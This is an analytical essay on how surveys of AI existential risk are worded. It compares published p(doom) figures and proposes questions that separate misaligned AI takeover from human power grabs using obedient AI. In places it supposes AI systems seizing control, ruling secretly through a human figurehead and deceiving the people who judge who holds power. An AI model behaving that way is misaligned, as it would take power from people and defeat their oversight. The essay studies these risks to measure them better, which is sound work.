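| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*: 25% | Existential-risk specialists | 2026 | To 2100 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Saeri and colleagues: 18% | AI experts | 2025 | To 2030 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost or authoritarian lock-in | Power centralisation | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
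| 2022 tournament, catastrophe: 12% and 2.13% | AI experts and superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people dead in five years | AI | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| 2022 tournament, extinction: 3% and 0.38% | AI experts and superforecasters | 2022 | To 2100 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | AI | No | No | Unclear | No |
| 2023 collaboration: 20% and 0.12% | Concerned group and sceptics | 2023 | To 2100 | Extinction or a million-year collapse | AI developments after 2022 | No | No | Unclear | No |
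| Forecasting Research Institute, if AI progress is rapid: 10% | AI experts | 2026 | To 2100 | Over 10% of people dead in five years | AI | No | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Christiano, takeover: 22% | One researcher | 2023 | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | AI systems govern the world | AI that doesn't share our values | No | No | Yes | No |
| Christiano, total: 46% | One researcher | 2023 | Within ten years of powerful AI | Future irreversibly messed up | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
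| Carlsmith: 5%, later over 10% | One researcher | 2021–22 | To 2070 | Nearly everyone permanently disempowered | Misaligned, power-seeking AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ord: 10% | One philosopher | 2020 | A hundred years | Humanity's potential destroyed | Unaligned AI | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shlegeris: 35% | One researcher | 2026 | Ten years | "AI takeover", undefined | Not stated | No | No | Yes | No |
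| Davidson: 10% | One researcher | 2025 | 30 years | Coup in the United States | People using AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The individual estimates by Christiano (22%), Carlsmith, Ord and Shlegeris treat the test cases in the same way. They all seem to be about misaligned takeover, so we can compare them if we allow for the different periods they cover. We have no comparable set for power grabs, because the three figures that clearly include the ruler case cover different things: a mixture of coups and monopolies (18%), every irreversible failure (46%) and a single country (10%).

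### Are specialists five times as worried as AI researchers?

The specialists' median is 25%, five times the AI researchers' 5%. The specialists' mean is 34.1%, only about twice the researchers' 16.2%, so the size of the gap depends partly on which average we use.

The difference in time periods can't explain the gap. The specialists' question covered only the years up to 2100, while the researchers' question had no deadline, which should have made the researchers' answers higher, if anything.

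Some of the gap could come from the causes counted, because the specialists could also count catastrophes that have nothing to do with AI. Ord's table gives a rough idea of how much. He put the total risk at 1 in 6 and the risk from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, which leaves about 7 percentage points for everything else. Subtracting 7 points from the specialists' 25% leaves 18%, still more than three times the researchers' figure.

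The difference in outcomes is harder to adjust for. The researchers were asked to count disempowerment only if it was as permanent and severe as extinction, while the specialists were asked to count any permanent disempowerment. One specialist put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. That specialist could consistently have given a much lower answer to the researchers' question. The specialists didn't give separate figures for extinction and disempowerment, so we can't tell how many of them could have done the same.

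There is good evidence that the choice of respondents can produce a gap this large. The audience at the Harvard event answered almost the same question as the AI researchers, and its median was in the 40–60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists several possible reasons for the difference besides self-selection, including an added remark about "unimpeded" AI development, a choice of ranges instead of a free answer, and two more years of AI progress. The summit's organisers warn that their respondents had probably already decided that these risks deserve special attention. Bensinger's specialists were asked in 2021 about AI only, and their median answer was 30%.

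Specialists are therefore very likely more worried than AI researchers, but nobody has shown that they are five times as worried. We also can't infer from the gap whether specialists worry more about power grabs, because it's unclear from either question whether the ruler case counts.

Asking everyone the same question avoids most of these problems. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general question that AI researchers were asked. Different wording can't explain the gap between the models' 10% and the researchers' 5%, though the models may have interpreted "disempowerment" differently from the researchers.

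### Researchers' 5% and the tournament's extinction forecasts

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and AI experts put it at 3%. The researchers' figure of 5% is about 13 times the superforecasters' figure.

Here too, the time limit probably explains little of the difference. When Grace's team limited the question to 100 years, the median stayed the same and the mean was only slightly lower. The survey year also matters little, because AI researchers in 2022 also gave a median of 5%, with a mean of 15.7%.

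The difference in outcome could explain much more of the gap between estimates. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people at 12%, and the superforecasters put it at 2.13%. The AI experts' extinction estimate is lower than the researchers' figure, but their catastrophe estimate is more than twice as high. The researchers' figure is thirteen times the superforecasters' extinction estimate, but only a little over twice their catastrophe estimate.

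Neither tournament question matches the researchers' question. The researchers' question covers permanent disempowerment even if nobody dies, but not a plague that kills a billion people if humanity recovers. It also includes extinction, so a consistent person's answer to it should be at least as high as their extinction forecast. The AI experts' 3% is compatible with an answer of 5% if they saw a 2% chance of severe disempowerment without near-extinction. To reach 5%, the superforecasters would have to think such disempowerment about twelve times as likely as near-extinction. That is possible, but some of the gap is probably real disagreement, because the tournament's two groups differed eightfold on an identical question.

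The similarity between 3% and 5% is at most weak evidence for either figure. One reader of the tournament results noticed that the organisers' background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%. Participants may have stayed close to the numbers they had just seen.

The figures can't be compared at all for power grabs. A researcher whose entire 5% was for a permanent, bloodless dictatorship could have given almost 0% in the tournament without changing their mind.

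### One person's takeover and another's doom

If Shlegeris meant misaligned takeover when he gave 35% for "AI takeover", his figure should be compared with Christiano's 22% for AI takeover, which makes Shlegeris more pessimistic by 13 points. People often treat 46% as Christiano's p(doom), but 24 of those 46 points are for futures without an AI takeover. Comparing Shlegeris's 35% with that 46% would make Christiano seem more pessimistic by 11 points.

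The real gap may be wider, because the two estimates cover different periods. Shlegeris's figure covers the next ten years, while Christiano's period starts only when powerful AI exists. Any chance that Shlegeris gives to a takeover after 2036 would add to his 35%. But if his "AI takeover" includes coups by people using obedient AI, part of his 35% corresponds to Christiano's other 24 points. Shlegeris also made his estimate after three more years of AI progress.

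A person's p(doom) can be lower than their probability of AI takeover, because some definitions of doom leave out some takeovers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* counts three outcomes as doom: extinction, near-extinction and a loss of autonomy in which humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It leaves out "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. That outcome would be a takeover in Christiano's sense. The paper also treats terrorists' misuse of AI as a route to doom, although such misuse involves no takeover by AI. A person who used both definitions could therefore give either one the higher probability.

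### How to set bounds

If a source gives no separate figure for power grabs, we can sometimes still work out a range for it. The lowest possible figure is the sum of the parts of the estimate that consist entirely of power grabs. The highest is the sum of all the parts that could include any power grabs.

Power grabs in which the AI obeys could account for anywhere from 0 to 24 percentage points of Christiano's 46%. They could fall under two of his four parts, mass death without a takeover (9%) and other irreversible failures (15%), which add up to 24. The lower bound is 0 because none of the parts consists entirely of such power grabs. His breakdown gives no reason to think the midpoint of 12 is more likely than 2 or 20.

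The bounds depend on what we count. If we include runaway cases, which Christiano would put under takeover, human attempts to seize power could account for anywhere from 0 to all 46 points.

The 24 points are also an upper limit on how much power grabs contribute to the 46%, not on how likely power grabs are. In the discussion of *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, one commenter described an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. That future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined. If Christiano agreed, he would leave it out of the 46%, so the probability he gives to a long dictatorship could be well above 24%.

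The same method works for some other estimates.

| Estimate | Total | Points that could come from obedient power grabs |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 46% | 0 to 24 |
| Alexander | 44% | 0 to 24, counting only regimes with abhorrent values |
| Reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 10.6% | 0 to 8 |
| Ord, all risks | About 17% | 0 to about 9, counting engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks and other human risks |

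A ranking of causes can also limit how much of the risk each cause could make up. The language models had to choose the most likely primary cause from four categories, and almost all chose loss of control. Suppose a model that chose it gives a total risk of 10%, and the four categories cover every cause without overlapping. Loss of control must then make up at least a quarter of the total, or 2.5 points. If power grabs all belong to one of the other categories, they can make up at most 5 points, because that category can't be larger than loss of control. Power grabs could therefore make up almost half the risk even though almost all the models chose loss of control as the most likely cause.

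There is no useful bound on how much of the AI researchers' 5% is misaligned takeover, because power grabs could account for anything from none to all of a respondent's answer. Another question in the survey, about eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043, doesn't narrow that range. Grace and colleagues found that taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below 50%, but that still allows for probabilities far above 5%. The specialists' 25% has the same problem, and some of it may not involve AI at all.

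Extinction forecasts put no upper bound on the chance of a power grab, because they don't include bloodless coups. A superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction at 0.38% could consistently put the chance of a permanent world dictatorship at 1% or at 50%.

### Lists of p(doom) values

Wikipedia lists about forty people's p(doom) values, which is convenient but encourages readers to compare them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the list as experts' estimates of the risk of "human extinction from losing control" of superintelligence. But the Wikipedia definition quoted in the paper's footnote covers all existentially catastrophic outcomes that result from AI. The list gives Dario Amodei's figure as 10–25%, with a note that it includes "intentional misuse".

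*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses Amodei's range in a similar way. It cites his figure, along with a 20% estimate from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, right after stating that experts broadly agree on the threat of catastrophe from *misaligned* AI. But Amodei's range was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". According to a note in the Wikipedia list, Bengio's 20% rests partly on the likelihood that "AI or humans themselves" would turn the technology against humanity. Neither percentage measures the risk from misalignment alone, though both men may well be very worried about it.

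Four other entries in the list show how different the figures are:

- Paul Christiano appears at 50% and Toby Ord at 10%. Christiano's figure is for any irreversible failure, as a note explains, while Ord's is for unaligned AI alone. Christiano's 22% for takeover is only about twice Ord's figure.
- Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Open Philanthropy, appears at 10–90%, but this isn't his estimate. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90%, in a scenario where transformative AI arrives very soon.
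- The computer scientist Scott Aaronson appears at 5–50%, "depending on the definition of doom". His figure covers all kinds of ways in which humans doom themselves with AI playing a causal role, so it could easily include power grabs.

Some entries also depend on a condition, such as somebody building superintelligence, and two conditions with the same name may differ. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research. The summit's organisers defined it as AI that can fully automate over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. A 20% risk "given AGI" could therefore refer to two different situations.

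News headlines have even less room for explanation. In May 2023 the Independent reported a "50% chance AI ends in 'doom'", days after Christiano published his breakdown, in which more than half of the 46% involved no AI takeover. Academic papers contain similar mistakes. Saeri and colleagues write in their introduction that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI extinction a chance of roughly 3%, but that was the median for AI experts, and the median for superforecasters was about an eighth as high. Saeri and colleagues are more careful with their own results, warning that they are difficult to compare with tournaments because their threshold for catastrophe was much lower.

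Some people who give a p(doom) distrust the term. *Varieties of doom* says its author used to give 12% in private conversations, with the caveat that "doom" was nebulous and mixed up several concepts.

### Does wording matter when people disagree so much?

For total risk, the evidence mostly supports the objection that differences in wording are minor because people disagree far more than any change of wording could explain. The AI researchers' answers to the general question had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 23 percentage points, while switching to the loss-of-control wording changed the mean by only 3.2 points.

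The 2023 collaboration is even better evidence, because both groups used the same detailed definition and discussed it for weeks. The concerned group's median was still 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the organisers expected the answer to one of their best short-term questions to close only about 5% of the gap by 2030. When they asked about a much broader outcome, the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median rose to 32% and the sceptics' to 1%, which still left a large gap.

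Someone deciding how to divide effort between misalignment and power grabs needs to know each one's share of the risk as well as the total. Two people who put the total at 40% and 0.4% might both attribute three-quarters of it to misalignment. Christiano's 46% could include 22 percentage points for misaligned takeover and none for power grabs using obedient AI, or 22 for misaligned takeover and 24 for such power grabs. In the first case, only misalignment needs attention, while in the second, power grabs are the slightly larger problem. This uncertainty comes entirely from how he grouped the outcomes.

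Disagreement between people also tends to average out in a large survey. With 1,321 respondents, the random error in the AI researchers' mean is only about 0.6 points. But if a question leaves out bloodless coups, they are missing from every answer, and surveying more people doesn't correct for that.

The concerned group's estimates in the 2023 collaboration show how much the choice of outcome can matter. For extinction, the sum of its medians for AI acting on purpose and AI acting by accident was 30 times its median for deliberate human use of AI. For a world of very low well-being, its median for deliberate human use was twice its median for AI without human direction. The group was small, so the exact ratios mean little. But a funder who saw only the extinction figures would spend almost everything on misalignment, while one who saw only the well-being figures might spend most of the money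 on preventing human misuse.

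## How could a survey ask about power grabs without these errors?

A survey that asked about lost freedom as well as mass death would be less misleading for that funder, but a permanent dictatorship is much harder to define than a death.

### What have survey designers found difficult?

The organisers of the 2023 collaboration, from the Forecasting Research Institute, at first wanted a definition of existential catastrophe close to Toby Ord's. In an online discussion of the results, they said they still had no satisfying criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" after several expert interviews. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and a million-year collapse would cover enough of the danger, so the organisers left dystopias out.

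One critic replied that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe they expected from AI takeover, because in most of their scenarios the economy booms and more than a million people survive. For example, AI systems might win legal rights, respect people's property and gradually earn nearly everything, without killing anyone.

Some participants cared more about takeover than about deaths, which is partly why the organisers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. But the organisers called this question "highly imperfect". A world in which people gladly choose to follow AI advisers could count as displacement, and it's unclear how to answer if humans and AI merge.

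The critic suggested that AI systems are in control if they could easily kill or torture humans whenever they wanted to. That test doesn't separate the two kinds of takeover, because a president's perfectly obedient robot army could also kill everyone if it wanted to. The critic then added the condition that either nobody meant the AI systems to take over from humans, or the people who appointed them would regret it. The critic thought it unfortunate that the definition had to be so complex.

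### When the answer is about other people's answers

Forecasters can sometimes avoid defining an outcome by predicting what a panel of experts will say about it, but a dispute in November 2025 showed how easily this goes wrong. In its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what percentage of panellists would choose each as the best match for reality in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, while a footnote described it as the probability that the panel would choose that scenario.

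These are three different quantities. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The respondent's best forecast is then that about 36% of the panel will choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%).

After two readers pointed out the problem, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The correction couldn't show which question people had thought they were answering, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

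The institute defended the format because it makes accuracy measurable. Someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still predict how their colleagues will vote. One critic suggested first asking people for their own probabilities, then separately asking for their predictions about the panel.

For power grabs, the difference could be very large. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will secretly rule through a human figurehead, but thinks a panel would notice only one time in five. The forecaster would then give a 2% chance that the panel will report such a takeover. Anyone who read that 2% as the forecaster's estimate of the takeover itself would miss four-fifths of the risk.

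### Do any recent questions already separate the two?

Several surveys from 2025 and 2026 come close to avoiding these errors. The organisers of the 2026 summit on existential security used almost ideal labels, "AI-enabled human takeover" and "misaligned AI takeover", but they asked only where the field should direct more effort, not how likely each takeover is. The labels also don't settle how to classify the runaway case, which fits both.

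Saeri and colleagues asked for separate probabilities for power centralisation and for AI pursuing its own goals, but they asked different groups of experts, and their wording mixes coups with ordinary inequality. In another question, all the experts could choose up to three risks that most concerned them. Power centralisation came second, chosen by 23.5%, while AI pursuing its own goals wasn't among the top five. This comparison is fairer because the same people considered both risks, but it measures concern rather than probability.

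The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 questions about mass death and authoritarian states don't specify who controls the AI. The AI Futures Project's guesses exclude AI takeover, but they cover only chief executives.

None of these sources asks the same people for the total risk of takeover and then for each kind's share of it.

### An illustrative set of questions

The questions below are illustrations that nobody has tested on respondents. They draw on the definition in Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to "severely disempower a majority of people" in a way that becomes entrenched and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse. The word "majority" avoids the argument about whether humanity has lost control while one human still rules. But an opening question about any takeover has to leave out who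 gains power, or it would exclude some takeovers.

1. What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, most of the world's people will have permanently lost control over who governs them, because of what AI systems do or what people do with them?
2. Suppose this happens. Divide 100% among these descriptions of the world at the end of 2100:
   - (a) A small group of people has final control, and the AI did what its principal wanted.
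   - (b) A small group of people has final control, but the AI did not do what its principal wanted.
   - (c) AI has final control, and its principal wanted this.
   - (d) AI has final control, and no principal wanted this.
   - (e) It is unclear who has final control, or somebody else has it.
3. How many of the points you gave to (c) and (d) are for futures in which a person or small group first tried to seize power using AI?
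4. For each description, what is the probability that the takeover or the new regime kills more than 10% of humanity within five years?

Respondents would also need a few rules:

- People have lost control only if they can't change who governs them even by striking, rebelling or waiting for the ruler to die.
- The principal is whoever somebody deliberately built or instructed the AI to serve, openly or secretly.
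- People have final control if the AI would obey their order to give the power back. If it is still enforcing a dead ruler's orders, count the ruler's group as being in control.
- If one takeover follows another, count them once, under whoever has final control at the end of 2100.
- Extinction counts only if it results from a takeover.

The rule about losing control is needed because billions of people already live under governments they can't vote out. The rule excludes ordinary dictatorships but might include one that no longer needs its subjects. Stead and Hobbs think AI could make such a dictatorship possible.

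The rule about a dead ruler is artificial, since a dead person controls nothing. But without it, the ruler case would move from (a) to (c) when the ruler died, even though the AI was still doing the same thing.

| Case | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | Counts, if worldwide | (a) | Not included | Below the threshold |
| Developer | Counts, if worldwide | (a), because the principal is the company head | Not included | Below the threshold |
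| Runaway | Counts, if worldwide | (d) | Included | Depends on what the AI does |
| Mass-death | Counts, if worldwide | (a) | Not included | Above the threshold, if the killing is fast enough |

Options (b) and (c) cover less likely cases. Option (b) would apply if an AI that was supposed to guard a parliament misread its orders and arrested the members, leaving a general in charge. Option (c) would have applied if ChaosGPT's makers had meant their instructions seriously and it had succeeded.

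Takeovers happen in 180 of the thousand invented futures used earlier, so a respondent whose beliefs matched those futures would answer 18% to question 1, 33% to (a), 67% to (d), and 11 points to question 3. Multiplying each of the last three answers by 18% gives 6% for power grabs in which the AI obeys, 12% for misaligned takeovers, and 2% for the runaway cases included in that 12%. The probability of a power grab of either kind is 6 + 2 = 8%. These answers cover every takeover, and nobody has to guess how much power grabs and misaligned takeovers overlap.

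Because question 1 leaves out deaths, it counts bloodless coups and misaligned takeovers that leave survivors. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, misaligned takeovers are more likely to leave survivors than not.

The questions still omit coups that stay within one country, which Davidson and colleagues see as a possible first step towards ruling the world. A survey could repeat questions 1 and 2 for a single country, as long as nobody added the national figure to the global one.

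### How to check the answers

A sensible first step would be to test whether people understand the questions. Saeri and colleagues had six experts talk through their reasoning while completing a draft of their survey. The experts thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic financial loss, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. But they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level. Pilot respondents for a survey on takeovers could sort the four test cases. If many put the developer case under (d), the definition of a principal isn't working.

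To find out whether wording changes the answers, a survey can give different versions to random halves of its sample, as the 2023 survey of AI researchers did. The versions should differ in only one way, whereas *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* made a comparison with those AI researchers in which more than one thing differed. For example, half the respondents could see an extra sentence in question 1 saying that rule by a small group using obedient AI counts.

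This kind of test needs a large sample. At the 2026 summit, 59 people answered and their estimates had a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. If the organisers had split them into two groups, the groups' averages would have had to differ by more than 12 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance variation. With the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, a difference of about 2.5 points would have been enough.

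Researchers can find inconsistent answers by asking the same people for the whole and the parts. However, question 2 forces the shares to add up to 100%, which hides any double counting. Researchers could instead ask a random half of respondents for the separate probabilities of (a) to (e) before asking for the total. If someone gives 6%, 1%, 1%, 12% and 2%, which add up to 22%, a total of 18% would be inconsistent. Researchers could then show respondents the mismatch and let them revise either figure.

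The researchers should publish means as well as medians, and should multiply each person's total by that person's shares before averaging. They should also publish anonymous individual answers, so others can check the calculation and divide the cases differently. Saeri and colleagues have made all their data public.

### Would people be able to answer?

Respondents tire of long definitions and stop reading them. In the disputed panel question, the scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. One critic suspected that people put most of their effort into comparing the scenarios. Saeri and colleagues decided not to divide their 24 risks further because this would have asked too much of their experts, who were already answering questions about severity, vulnerability and responsibility.

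This is a good reason to ask about fewer topics, but a weaker reason to leave terms undefined, because respondents then have to invent their own definitions. If a survey has room for only two questions, the most useful would be question 1 and a simpler version of question 2 that asks only who has final control. Those two would prevent most omission and absorption. The question about deaths could go to a random subset of respondents.

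A more basic difficulty is that nobody may ever be able to tell who has final control. *Long list of AI questions* suggests leaving difficult outcomes to a "resolution council", whose members would judge them subjectively. That could work for a national coup next year, but it would work badly for a permanent world dictatorship. The ruler could decide what the council was allowed to say, and an AI hiding behind a figurehead would try to deceive the council.

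Question 2 is therefore unsuitable for a tournament with prizes. It can still measure what people believe, just as someone can give a probability that a historical figure was murdered even if the evidence has been lost. Researchers could ask the same people about nearer events that a council could judge, such as whether auditors will find a secret loyalty in a widely used model by 2030. Those answers would show who forecasts well on related subjects, though not whether they are right about 2100. A large share for (e) would mean that respondents expect it to be unclear who is in control.

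The answers could also suggest false precision. Someone who answers 5% to question 1 and gives 3% of that to (b) has implied a probability of 0.15%, and hardly anyone can tell 0.15% from 0.3%. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their descriptions of the harm levels could have moved some risks across the 10% line. Unsure respondents may also spread their points evenly over the options they see. That may have happened in the 2020 survey of specialists, in which all five named scenarios got similar medians.

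Rounding the results would help, and so would combining (b), (c) and (e) in the published summary if few people use them. Researchers could also test whether respondents divide the total evenly among the options by giving half of them three options instead of five. If the share for (a) rises sharply with fewer options, that share partly reflects the layout of the form. But a single total is no more precise than a rough division of it, and readers would have to divide it themselves with less information than the respondents had.
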